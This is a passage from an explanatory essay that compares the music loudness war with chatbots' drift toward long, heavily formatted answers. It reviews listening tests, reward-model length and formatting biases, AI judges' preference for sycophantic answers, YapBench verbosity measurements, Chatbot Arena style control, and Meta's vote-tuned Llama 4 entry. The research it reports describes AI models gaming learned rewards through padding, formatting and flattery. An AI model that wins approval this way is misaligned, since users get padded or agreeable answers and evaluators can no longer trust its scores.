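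People at home do some of the volume matching themselves. In *Loudness Normalisation*, Ronan, Sazdov and Ward cite an experiment in which listeners were likely to turn the sound down after a rise of 2 or 3 dB, but didn't respond to a drop until it reached 6 dB. A record slightly louder than its neighbours may therefore keep its advantage, while a much louder one probably loses it when listeners turn it down.

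### How much of the preference was volume

Croghan reports 24 listeners in her experiment, 14 of them musicians, though Campbell, Paterson and van der Linde (2017), in *Listener preferences for alternative dynamic-range-compressed audio configurations*, give 23 in their summary of the published article. She and her colleagues obtained unmastered recordings of a rock song and Mozart's overture to *The Magic Flute* from the engineers, and used about 13 seconds of each. They made five versions of each excerpt with a limiter, which took between 4 and 20 dB off the highest peaks, and kept a sixth version without limiting. Listeners compared every pair of versions in both orders, and marked which they preferred and how strongly (slightly, moderately or much). They did this with and without the volume matched, and the whole task took each listener about six hours over several visits.

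The table gives the average levels of the rock excerpt. The lightest setting raises the level by 8 dB with 4 dB of limiting because the unlimited version's peaks were 4 dB below the maximum.

| Taken off the highest peaks | Average level, volume not matched | Average level, volume matched |
|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | −20.8 dBFS | −20.8 dBFS |
| 4 dB | −12.9 dBFS | −20.8 dBFS |
| 8 dB | −9.2 dBFS | −20.7 dBFS |
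| 12 dB | −6.8 dBFS | −21.8 dBFS |
| 16 dB | −5.7 dBFS | −21.9 dBFS |
| 20 dB | −5.4 dBFS | −22.4 dBFS |

When the volume wasn't matched, listeners on average preferred some limiting to none. For the rock excerpt, preference rose until the limiter was taking 8 dB off the peaks, then levelled off. For the Mozart, it rose at first and then fell. With the volume matched, listeners were indifferent to up to 8 dB of limiting on the rock excerpt and 4 dB on the Mozart, and liked heavier limiting less. So they had preferred the lightly limited versions because they were louder, as the first step of the argument requires. Heavy limiting also seems to have made the music sound worse, which the extra volume had partly hidden.

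Croghan also measured five commercial rock and pop recordings from 2006 to 2011, and their average level was −7.2 dBFS, between the 8 dB and 12 dB settings in the table. If her rock excerpt is typical, labels were making recordings slightly louder than the level at which extra loudness stopped winning comparisons with unmatched volume. They were also past the level at which it began to count against a recording at equal volume.

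The harm from heavy limiting is less certain than the advantage of volume. Croghan matched the excerpts with a computer model of hearing, because compressed sound can seem louder than uncompressed sound of the same energy. She therefore turned the heavily limited versions down further, and listeners then rated them as quieter than the others. The most heavily limited rock version had an average level 1.6 dB below the unlimited one. If listeners can mistake a 1 dB difference for higher quality, as in Bob Katz's anecdote, they may have disliked the heavily limited versions partly because they were quieter. Croghan suggests that the listeners heard little difference in loudness and may have based their loudness ratings on some other impression. The result for light limiting on rock doesn't have this problem, since the levels of those versions agreed to within about 0.1 dB.

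Listeners also disagreed more than the averages suggest. When the volume of the rock excerpt was not matched, 14 listeners had a favourite amount of limiting and disliked both more and less of it, nine liked each louder version better than the last, and one preferred no limiting. The corresponding numbers for the Mozart were 16, three and five. So more than a third of these listeners responded to rock as the labels supposed the public did, and neither musical training nor age predicted which listeners would.

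### What listeners dislike, and whether they notice

Croghan limited the finished mix, as a mastering engineer does, but engineers also compress single instruments before mixing them. Campbell and colleagues tested whether this matters. They made 13 versions of a 10-second excerpt by a pop band, all with the same average energy. One was uncompressed, and the other 12 covered every combination of two ratios, two thresholds and three places to apply the compression (each instrument, groups such as the drums or the vocals, or the whole mix). The gentler ratio was 1.8:1, which means that a sound 1.8 dB over the threshold comes out 1 dB over it. The limiting ratio was 10:1. The compressor acted on 8% of the signal at the higher threshold (called "moderate" in the paper) and on 25% at the lower one (called "heavy").

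Each of 130 listeners compared one version with all 13, including itself, in less than five minutes. After correction for the number of comparisons, listeners chose two versions at rates that differed from chance. They chose compression with a gentle ratio and a heavy threshold more often than expected when it was applied to each instrument separately, and they chose heavy limiting of the whole mix, the version closest to loudness-war mastering, less often.

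In Campbell and colleagues' detailed results, listeners chose each moderately compressed version, and the uncompressed one, about as often as chance would predict. The researchers conclude that listeners prefer moderate compression to none, but it is safer to say that listeners tolerated it. Forced choices also make it hard to tell liking from disliking, as the researchers acknowledge, because votes withheld from one version must go to another. The experimenters also kept the compressor's reaction times fixed, whereas an engineer would have adjusted them by ear, so professional limiting of a whole mix might have fared better.

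The remasters that fans complain about make a more realistic test, and the evidence that listeners dislike them is weak. In *Perceptual Effects of Dynamic Range Compression in Popular Music Recordings*, Hjortkjær and Walther-Hansen (2014) matched the loudness of 15 originals and their more compressed remasters, chosen because critics had said the remasters sounded worse. They played 15-second clips to 22 music students, who could repeat a pair as often as they liked before choosing. The students preferred the original in 54.4% of choices, which was not significantly different from half (p = .12). Each pair came up twice, and the students reversed their choice on 46% of the repeats, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

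This counts against the critics, whose complaints imply an obvious difference, but it doesn't show that there is none. A result of 54.4% with that p-value is compatible with a true preference for the originals of about 49% to 60%. A 55% preference would hardly matter to somebody choosing a CD, but in the earlier calculation a 55% win rate was enough for preference training to increase a style's share of a model's answers from half to 88%. The comparison is also flawed because remastering engineers change the tonal balance and stereo image as well as the compression, and some students may have already known one version.

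The choice of music also affects the result. In a 2014 test, Taylor and Martens asked listeners to choose among seven levels of compression, matched in loudness, for each of five pieces in different genres. The preferred level varied with the piece and the listener's age group. Taylor and Martens suggest more tentatively that it also depends on how much of a genre a person has heard. In Wendl and Lee's *The Effect of Dynamic Range Compression on Loudness and Quality Perception* (2014), listeners' ratings of loudness and quality were correlated for rock and jazz but not for electronic music. Both results fit Deruty's view that heavy limiting suits some styles and spoils others.

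Several experimenters have tested whether people can hear the compression at all. In an ABX test, a listener hears A, then B, then a sample X that is identical to one of them, and says which one X matches. In one such test, 49 untrained listeners did no better than chance with up to 12 dB of limiting. The 20 professionals in *The perception of hyper-compression by mastering engineers* (2017) got 17 of 24 conditions right on average. In his thesis, Ronan (2023) concludes that training strongly influences such judgments, and that whether the damage is audible depends partly on the music.

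Croghan's listeners did notice heavy limiting, but they heard the same 13 seconds hundreds of times, and her strongest settings went well beyond 12 dB. Ordinary listeners probably miss much of what engineers object to. This strengthens the case that people preferred loud records for their volume, since most could hear little other difference. It also weakens the case that the records harmed anyone, unless the harm builds up without listeners noticing its cause.

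### Listening fatigue

Many engineers believe that heavily limited records become more tiring the longer they play, so that a listener who enjoys one song has had enough well before the end of the album. If they are right, the matched tests would miss the main drawback of loud mastering, because none played a recording for longer than 15 seconds at a stretch. But Vickers, who took the complaint seriously, found in 2010 that hardly any experiments had tested it.

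Ronan and colleagues offer a possible mechanism. When a compressor acts on a whole mix, a loud drum hit briefly pulls down the voice and guitars too, so all the parts rise and fall together. The ear uses shared changes in loudness to decide which sounds belong to one source. A listener trying to follow the bass line would therefore have to work harder, while someone with music on in the background might even prefer the blend. Croghan cites an experiment by Michael Stone and colleagues in which compression increased the mental effort people needed to separate two voices talking at once, though the task was short and used speech rather than music.

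Fatigue is difficult to measure, partly because the tests themselves are tiring. Campbell's participants indicated informally that they would put up with only about five minutes of comparing clips, and an experimenter who kept them for two hours could not easily separate the effect of the mastering from that of the chair and the headphones. A person can hear an album for the first time only once, so a proper trial needs separate groups, large enough to average out differences in taste. At home, people skip songs, change the volume and stop when they have had enough, so the most fatigued listeners may contribute the least listening. Asking people how tired they feel invites those who have read about the loudness war to give the expected answer.

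Dos Santos, Hugonnet and Avan (2023) avoided some of these difficulties in *Overcompressed Sound, a New Auditory Risk* by testing guinea pigs, which hear over much the same range of frequencies as humans. They played the animals Adele's "I Miss You" for four hours, either in its original form or heavily compressed. Both versions had the same average level of 102 dBA, close to the legal limit for French concert halls. They then measured the stapedius reflex, in which a small muscle in the middle ear tightens in response to loud sound. Right after the music, the reflex had fallen to about 40% of its normal strength in both groups. A day later it had almost fully recovered in the 14 animals that heard the original, but in the 11 that heard the compressed version it stayed near 40% and had hardly changed after a week. Neither group showed a lasting effect in the inner ear.

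Because the average level was equal, volume can't explain the difference. The team suspects that compression removes the brief quiet moments in which auditory nerve cells recover. This is the best evidence so far that compression can have a delayed effect that a quick comparison would miss, but the experiment used only one song at an extreme level. Ronan and colleagues cite measurements in Canadian homes where people's preferred listening level averaged 61 dB, about 40 dB lower, and nobody knows whether the effect occurs at that level. A weakened reflex in a guinea pig is also very different from a person growing tired of an album. In their July 2025 slides, *Emerging issues*, dos Santos, Hugonnet and colleagues themselves warn that fatigue does not mean damage, and they describe the influence on people's subjective evaluation as mild and indirect.

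### Weeks of exposure and a change of taste

An experiment from the 1950s that followed listeners for weeks counts against the expectation that people tire of poor sound. Campbell and colleagues recount how a researcher named Kirk asked 210 college students to compare recordings that differed in fidelity. He filtered five phonograph recordings, including a string quartet, an orchestra and a man speaking, to four frequency ranges each. The widest ran from 30 to 15,000 Hz, nearly the full range of human hearing, and the narrowest from 180 to 3,000 Hz, which is closer to a telephone's range. The students liked the widest version least.

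Kirk then divided them into two groups. One attended thirteen 40-minute sessions of full-range music, and the other heard music cut to the narrowest range. When they repeated the original test, both groups' preferences had shifted towards what they had been hearing. The first group chose the high-fidelity recordings significantly more often than before, while the second now significantly preferred the narrow-range ones.

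A poorer sound does not have to become irritating with use. People may come to like it, and may even find the better version strange. Kirk's second group not only got used to the poorer sound but came to choose it over the alternative. The students' first preference probably arose in the same way, since most of what they had heard until then was low-quality AM radio.

Ronan and colleagues think something similar may have happened with loud records. They suggest that listeners judge a recording against their memory of how music normally sounds, and that a collection full of heavily limited songs would shift that standard. In a 1986 experiment, before the CD loudness war was properly under way, Willem Wagenaars and colleagues found that people preferred compressed music only when there was noise in the room. Ronan and colleagues propose repeating it with listeners who grew up on loud records,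 which would be a good test of whether taste has changed. Compression may help in noise only if the music has a wide dynamic range to begin with. Taylor and Miranda studied people listening to contemporary pop through earbuds in noisy places and found no evidence that heavy compression helped.

However, people apparently still prefer some qualities that they have had little chance to get used to. Sean Olive, whose work Campbell and colleagues also describe, compared 128 kbit/s MP3s with CD-quality sound, using school and college students who had presumably heard plenty of compressed files and cheap loudspeakers. The most experienced listeners preferred CD quality about 80% of the time, and the others about 65%. The students also preferred the most accurate of four loudspeakers. Kirk altered the range of frequencies, not the compression, so his result shows that taste can adapt to a poorer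 sound but not that it has adapted to compression.

His experiment also makes it hard to test the fourth step by asking people what they prefer after a month. If exposure shifts taste towards whatever people have been given, they may prefer it at the end only because they have got used to it. The same applies to chatbot users, who may be content even if they have lost something. To detect such a loss, a researcher would need a measure that doesn't depend on acquired taste, such as how much people remember, how tired they are or how long they choose to continue.

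The listening tests support the first step of the argument, at least for volume, and give some reason to think that heavy limiting of a whole mix makes music sound worse at equal loudness. They didn't test amplification or escalation, because listeners' choices had no effect on how later records were made. The engineers may be right about fatigue over long use, but in the only experiment here that gave people weeks of a poorer sound, they ended up preferring it.

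## Length and formatting in models trained on learned rewards

Preference training, unlike the listening tests, feeds people's choices back into the product, so researchers can measure whether it amplifies what people chose. Amplification can happen at two points. A reward model may give a feature more weight than the voters did, and training against its scores may then make the feature more common in the language model's answers. Length is the best-studied feature, partly because it is easy to measure.

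### A reward for length alone

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied RLHF to a seven-billion-parameter Llama model in three settings. In WebGPT, people compared pairs of answers to general questions. For technical questions from Stack Exchange, the answer with more upvotes counted as the better one. In RLCD, a set of conversations, no person voted. A language model wrote both answers, and the one it wrote after an instruction to be unhelpful, for example, counted as the worse one.

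Training raised the scores and lengthened the answers in every setting. To see how much of the gain came from length, the researchers grouped answers from before and after training by length, in 20-token bins (a token is a word or part of one), and compared scores within each bin. On WebGPT, the average score rose by 0.82 overall, but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
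|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before RLHF | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| Average length after RLHF | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Share of the score gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model after RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2% is imprecise because the WebGPT answers from before and after training hardly overlapped in length, which left few bins to compare. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the lengths overlapped more and the share rose to 15%. Stack Exchange may have the highest share because its answers were already close to the maximum length before training.

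In the length-only runs, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model, which was built from thousands of preference judgments, with a formula that scored an answer by how close it came to a target length. The resulting models beat the starting model about as often as models trained with ordinary RLHF did. Training with the reward model therefore probably changed little besides length that the judges noticed.

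The judges were simulations built on OpenAI's models, and they may have favored longer answers. But length can't fully explain their choices. When the researchers drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, it won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although these answers were longer on average than those of the model trained on length. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty explains the difference. Repetitive filler is very unlikely under the starting model, so it incurs a large penalty, and the model can reach the target length with a smaller one by describing things more fully. Without the penalty, answers in these two settings grew longer still, yet their win rates fell to 53% and 51%. Rewarding length alone thus seems to have added some useful content.

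The preferences in the data favoured longer answers only slightly. Always picking the longer answer would have matched 56% of them on WebGPT, 60% on Stack Exchange and 63% on RLCD. Yet when the reward models scored eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between score and length was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. On most training pairs, the two answers received similar scores. When the scores differed more, the longer answer usually had the higher one, even if the shorter answer was the preferred one in the data. The reward models apparently learned length more easily than other qualities, so a slight preference for longer answers in the data led to a strong correlation between length and score.

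Balancing the data sometimes prevented this. The researchers dropped pairs from Stack Exchange until longer and shorter answers had won equally often. The correlation between length and reward nearly disappeared, and RLHF then shortened the answers from 203 tokens to 148. The simulated judges preferred these answers to those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing left the reward model barely better than chance, at 53%. It may have learned mostly about length from the human votes, though it also had fewer pairs to learn from after balancing. On RLCD, a correlation of 0.62 remained after balancing, so uneven data can't be the only cause.

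### Whether the longer answers contained more

Good answers are often long, and preference training may lengthen answers because people rightly want more in them. In *Beyond “Just Style”*, an appendix to his textbook, Lambert argues that style is intertwined with the information it conveys. He shows two answers to a question about what RLHF is, from before and after preference training of Tülu 3, an open family of models. The later answer is about twice as long and full of numbered lists and bold headings, even though the training method included a control on length.

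Lambert describes the information in the two answers as similar, but the longer one explains that the system compares pairs of actions and infers a reward function from the choices, while the shorter one only lists preferences among several kinds of feedback. Someone who wanted to know how RLHF works could reasonably vote for the longer answer for that reason alone. Lambert also concedes part of the critics' case, since he thinks longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people judging quickly.

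*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Hu and colleagues that supports the objection. Hu's team concluded that longer answers win comparisons judged by AI mainly because they carry more information.

The bins that Singhal and colleagues used can't separate length from content. If a model learned in training to mention an important exception, its answer would move into a higher bin, and the gain would look like an effect of length. Later researchers therefore wrote the pairs themselves. They padded an answer while trying to add nothing of substance, then checked whether the padded version beat the original. Some also made a shorter version by cutting content. A judge that prefers the original to both versions is responding to content.

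### Exaggerating one feature at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, applied this method to five features: length, list formatting, technical jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature. Rewriting by a language model also leaves other traces, such as smoother phrasing, that could affect the score. So they had the exaggerated answer rewritten back to a plain version and compared the two rewrites.

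The study tested each feature on 100 questions. The questions for length, lists and jargon came from real users of a public chatbot site, the ones for agreement expressed an opinion, and the ones for vagueness were mostly research questions about language technology. Four reward models scored the pairs of answers. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority decided the human preference.

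The reward models chose the exaggerated version more than 60% of the time overall, including 89.5% of the time for lists and 60.1% for length. Across the five features, they disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half the pairs, which is worse than chance. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because three hurried judgments are a noisy measure of what people want, and another three might have gone the other way.

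The high figure for lists may reflect human taste rather than a bias in the reward models, since people chose the list version about as often as the reward models did, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. This doesn't show whether that taste serves people well. Agreement with the user is harder to interpret. Reward models and people chose the more agreeable answer at similar rates, but they made different choices on roughly 40% of pairs.

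Length was a weaker case than the title suggests, and the added words sometimes carried information. In the paper's example, a 10-word sentence on the benefits of exercise grows to 41 words. Much of the added text is inflated wording, but the longer version also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol. A judge might have preferred it for that detail.

To find the source of these preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, on which all four reward models had been trained. When only one answer in a pair had list formatting, it had won 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it had won 54.4% of the time. They then measured the correlation between each exaggerated feature and winning in their own rewritten pairs. The average was −0.12 for people's choices and +0.36 for a reward model's, which means that people, on average,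 slightly disliked the features the reward model favored.

Jargon fits the amplification explanation best, since it had a lead of a few points in the data and the reward models strongly preferred it, while people did not. But this evidence is a correlation between the data and the models' later preferences. The researchers also retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which the losing answer displayed the feature. Disagreement with people fell by 17 points for jargon and 23 for vagueness, but by only 3 for length, and it rose slightly for lists and agreement. The retraining shows that data can change a reward model's preferences, but it doesn't prove that the original imbalance created them.

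### Implanting a taste for lists

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in which they deliberately put a bias into preference data. They removed every pair in which an answer contained lists or bold text from a large set of preference pairs, then trained a reward model on the rest. When two answers were identical except that one used a list, the model scored the list version higher 51% of the time, which is close to chance.

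Next they added a small number of pairs in which the winner had a list and the loser was the same answer without it. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, the reward model picked the answer with the list 71.5% of the time, and at 0.7% it did so 77.5% of the time. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the share of times the model picked the bold version from 57.5% to 88%. The full set had about 72,000 pairs before any were removed, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs.

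Those few hundred pairs were unusually easy to learn from, because the answers in each pair differed only in format and the formatted one always won. In real votes, the answers also differ in accuracy, tone and much else, and the votes contradict one another. The result therefore shows how sensitive a reward model can be to a clear, consistent signal, but not that a similar share of careless voters would have the same effect.

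The researchers then trained language models on the biased scores. They started with a version of Llama 3 that already used bold text and lists heavily, and direct preference optimisation made both more common. This happened even with the reward model whose training data contained no lists or bold text, so removing examples with that formatting wasn't enough to prevent the increase.

The training procedure also affected how much formatting the model used. In offline training, the model learns from a single batch of its own answers, scored in advance. In iterative training, the model writes new answers after each round, and the reward model scores them for the next round. One iterative round on 20,000 prompts produced about as much formatting as offline training on 60,000, and later rounds produced more. Standard RLHF, which also scores new answers throughout training, produced more formatting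 than offline training too.

Zhang and colleagues reset the KL penalty's starting point after every round, which likely contributed because the penalty then applied only to the model's latest changes. In the earlier example, the optimum for a style with a 55% win rate was to appear in 88% of answers at β = 0.1. If the starting point is then reset to 88%, the optimum rises to 98% in a second round and 99.8% in a third. In the real runs, bold text appeared in well under half of the answers, but the calculation shows that a penalty does little to limit a style's spread if developers keep resetting its starting point.

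Reward models can also favor plain text over formatted text. Zhang and colleagues tested seven existing preference models on pairs of responses that were identical except for one kind of formatting. The version with emojis won 97% of comparisons with one model and 15% with another. Bold text won 99% with one and 37.5% with another. A model trained on data meant to remove several known biases picked lists 84% of the time, compared with 68.5% for the model it was based on.

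### Newer reward models and padded answers

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found a similar split over length. They tested an older reward model, published in 2023 and based on the DeBERTa network, and four newer ones, including the leader of a public ranking. For each of a set of school maths problems, they collected a correct solution of about 171 words and an incorrect one of about 184. They then had a language model expand the correct solution to about 477 words without changing the answer. A reward model that scored solutions only on correctness would rank the correct one above the incorrect one equally often at either length.

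| Reward model | Chose the concise correct solution | Chose the padded correct solution | Length correlation, general prompts | Length correlation, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +0.17 | +0.30 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | +0.09 | −0.02 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | +0.07 | −0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −0.06 | +0.03 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | +0.13 | +0.02 |

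The old model, DeBERTa, couldn't tell correct solutions from wrong ones of similar length, but it easily favored the correct one when that one was padded. All four newer models did worse when the correct solution was padded. One chose the correct solution over a wrong one 81% of the time before padding and 56% after. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the newer models' developers had selected their training data to remove the preference for long answers. That is plausible, but the newer models also differ from DeBERTa in size and design, and no experiment isolated the effect of the data. Scoring padded solutions lower may also be partly reasonable, because a solution stretched to nearly three times its length is worse to read, though a correct one should still beat a wrong one.

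The last two columns of the table come from a different test, in which each reward model scored 64 ordinary answers to the same prompt. On general prompts, three of the four newer models still gave slightly higher scores to longer answers, and on mathematics their scores hardly depended on length. So the newer models penalize solutions that are far longer than usual, but the penalty largely disappears over the normal range of lengths. On a broad benchmark, longer answers scored higher with all five models, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.61. However, that benchmark pools answers to different prompts, and answers to prompts that call for length may score highly for other reasons.

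The correlations between length and reward within a single prompt matter most for training, because training raises or lowers the probability of one answer relative to others to the same question. Singhal and colleagues measured the same kind of correlation in 2023 and found values from 0.55 to 0.72, compared with −0.06 to +0.13 for the four newer models. The comparison is rough because the prompts and the models that wrote the answers were different, but the drop is very large. At least among publicly available reward models, the pressure towards length seems to have become much weaker, and developers achieved this while still training on comparisons.

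Removing a reward model's bias towards length doesn't make it neutral, because other superficial preferences remain. The five reward models chose a correct answer over a wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often, on average, when the correct answer began by admitting uncertainty. All five also gave somewhat higher scores to text that was typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Fein and colleagues didn't use these reward models to train a language model, so their results show which styles the reward models favour, but not how a chatbot trained with them would write.

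### When the judge is an AI

Developers often have a language model compare chatbot answers instead of people, because it is cheap and fast. They use its choices to build training data and to decide which version of a chatbot is better. If the judging model favors length and formatting more than people do, a chatbot can become wordy or heavily formatted even if no human voter wanted that.

Zhang and colleagues found bold text in 43% of the answers GPT-4 preferred and 17% of those it rejected, across nearly 170,000 of its judgements. People also preferred bold text, but less strongly. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three commercial models acting as judges picked the more sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about half for people. Borisov and colleagues describe an experiment by Chiang and Lee in which GPT-4 systematically favoured long answers even when they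 were wrong and the short alternative was right.

Not all AI judges prefer longer answers. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five language models 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so that a fair verdict would be a tie. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one, which could be chance, but Llama's margin of 22 for the longer answer is unlikely to be.

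Soumik also used 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was incomplete because it had been cut off. Every judge chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Claude and GPT-4o, which gave no credit for padding, still favored the longer answer when the shorter one was missing something, as a good judge should.

Formatting had a larger effect than length. When only the formatting differed, four of the five judges strongly favoured the formatted version, with margins from +0.40 to +0.76. Two people who judged 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while the same four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people are too few to represent readers in general, but if the gap is anywhere near that large, much of the bold text and bullet points in chatbots' answers could come from automated judging rather than from the quick human votes that critics blame.

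### How much chatbots overshoot

Borisov and colleagues used a benchmark called YapBench to measure excess length in the answers users see, rather than the preferences of reward models and judges. It has 304 prompts that need only a very short answer, and the researchers wrote the shortest sufficient answer to each. Of these, 126 ask for a single fact, 118 ask for one line of code or a command, and 60 contain almost nothing, such as a stray number or the word "help", so the best reply is a brief request for clarification. A reply's score is the number of characters it has beyond the short answer. A model's overall index is the average of its median scores for the three kinds of prompt.

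An excess of 40 or 50 characters is harmless. A model asked for the largest planet uses 43 extra characters if it replies with a full sentence instead of "Jupiter." Index values for the 76 models ranged from 23 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 1,427 for GLM-4.5. When asked who discovered penicillin, one model wrote several paragraphs that covered the drug's wartime development and the 1945 Nobel Prize.

Newer models had a slight tendency to be wordier. Across the 57 models with known release dates, the correlation between date and index was 0.21, which is weak enough to be chance (p is about .12). The tersest model was one of the oldest, and OpenAI trained it with RLHF, so preference training doesn't inevitably produce long-winded answers.

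The benchmark doesn't test what causes the excess. Models may have learned it from worked examples, or a company may have decided that friendly elaboration suits its product. Uncertainty may also contribute. Borisov and colleagues cite a finding by Yusen Zhang and others that models tend to write more when unsure, and their wordier answers are often less accurate. The prompts are also a narrow sample of what people ask, and the researchers sent them without the system prompts that companies use in their own apps.

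Comparisons within a single company are still informative. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had an index of 97 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of 333, although both faced the same competitors. The index for OpenAI's models rose from 51 for GPT-4 to 253 for GPT-4 Turbo, then fell to 167 for GPT-4o, 101 for GPT-5 and 87 for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Competition among chatbot makers hardly eased over those years. On these simple prompts, at least, OpenAI cut the excess by about two thirds from its peak, which is hard to reconcile with a race that no company can leave without losing out.

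## Public voting on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot makers have much to gain from a high rank on Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on which of two unnamed models gave the better answer, and little from a good score on YapBench. If competition for votes pushes companies towards an ever showier style, the effect should be easiest to see on Chatbot Arena.

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It has also been called LMSYS and LMArena, and the company that runs it is now called Arena. A visitor types any question, reads two answers side by side, and picks one, declares a tie or rejects both. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the visitor votes. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) analysed 128,317 votes, of which 17% were ties and 15% rejected both answers.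 Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model to the votes, which gives one score to each language model instead of one to each answer, and ranks the language models by score.

A high rank is worth money because people outside the companies rely on it. *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025) describes the voters as model enthusiasts and says that billions of dollars of investment now depend partly on their scores. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every major lab uses the leaderboard and that Arena's paid evaluations bring in $100 million a year. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, up from $1.7 billion in January.

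### Taking style out of the ranking

In 2024 the organisers wondered why GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high when many users thought Anthropic's Claude models were better. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control, a method for estimating which model people prefer after statistically removing the effect of length and formatting.

For every vote, the organisers counted the tokens, headers, bold passages and lists in both answers. They turned each count into a relative difference:

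z = (feature_A − feature_B) / (feature_A + feature_B).

An extra 20 tokens therefore matter a lot if the other answer has 20 (z = 0.33), but hardly at all if it has 500 (z = 0.02). They rescaled the differences to make them comparable and added them to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄))).

Here r is a model's score, and each w is the weight of one feature. LMSYS fitted the scores and weights together, which works because a model's answers vary in length. If model A beats model B mainly when A's answer is longer, the weight on length goes up, whereas if A wins regardless of length, its score goes up.

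Length had a weight of 0.249, far more than lists (0.031), headers (0.024) or bold text (0.019). If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer than its rival would win 56% of votes between two equally good models. The same lead in lists would win only 51%. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the weight on lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent appeal of lists probably came from the length of the answers containing them. But Soumik found that formatting influenced AI judges more than length did.

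The table shows how some ranks changed across the whole leaderboard.

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
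| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

GPT-4o mini and xAI's Grok-2-mini lost the most, and Claude 3 Opus gained the most. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to joint first, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to seventh, and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to 11th. The announcement also describes Llama 3.1 405B as rising substantially, but it stayed sixth overall and rose only one place on hard prompts. Five of the models LMSYS listed had shared sixth place, so a small change in score could move a model many places. The top of the table hardly changed, which suggests style helped some weaker models but didn't determine which were the strongest.

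Style control is a weaker test than loudness matching. Croghan's listeners chose between recordings played at equal volume, but Arena voters did not see answers matched for length, so the regression can only estimate how they would have voted if they had. LMSYS acknowledged that longer answers may also be better, for instance when they show the steps in a reasoning problem. In such cases, style control removes credit that a model earned by being thorough. LMSYS hoped to settle the question with randomised trials.

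Arena still uses style control, which its *FAQ* describes as an extension of the Bradley-Terry model. In August 2025 the company set its leaderboard for search answers to the ordinary formula, without style control, because style seemed to affect those votes differently. That decision, recorded in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, implies that style control was already the default for ordinary chat. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also uses style control.

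In 2026 Arena used the same technique to correct two other biases. It had begun turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. Users in these chats favoured the answer on the left, and they also favoured answers from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. The second bias may mean that people prefer a style they have just been reading, much as Kirk's students came to prefer the sound quality they had been given. But it could also mean that a model is better at continuing a conversation that a related model began.

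For companies seeking a high rank, style control works somewhat like loudness normalisation. Making answers longer should no longer raise a model's score unless the extra text also makes them better. But style control only adjusts for the features in the regression, and the 2024 version did not include emojis or friendliness.

### The Llama 4 that people voted for

Critics' best-known example is from April 2025, when Meta entered a special version of its new Llama 4 Maverick model. In *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, Goedecke describes this version's answers as very long and full of emojis, and says it ranked second. Meta released a different version for download, which ranked 32nd when it replaced the special version on the leaderboard.

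Arena said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena released the results of more than 2,000 comparisons for public review and said it would tighten its rules.

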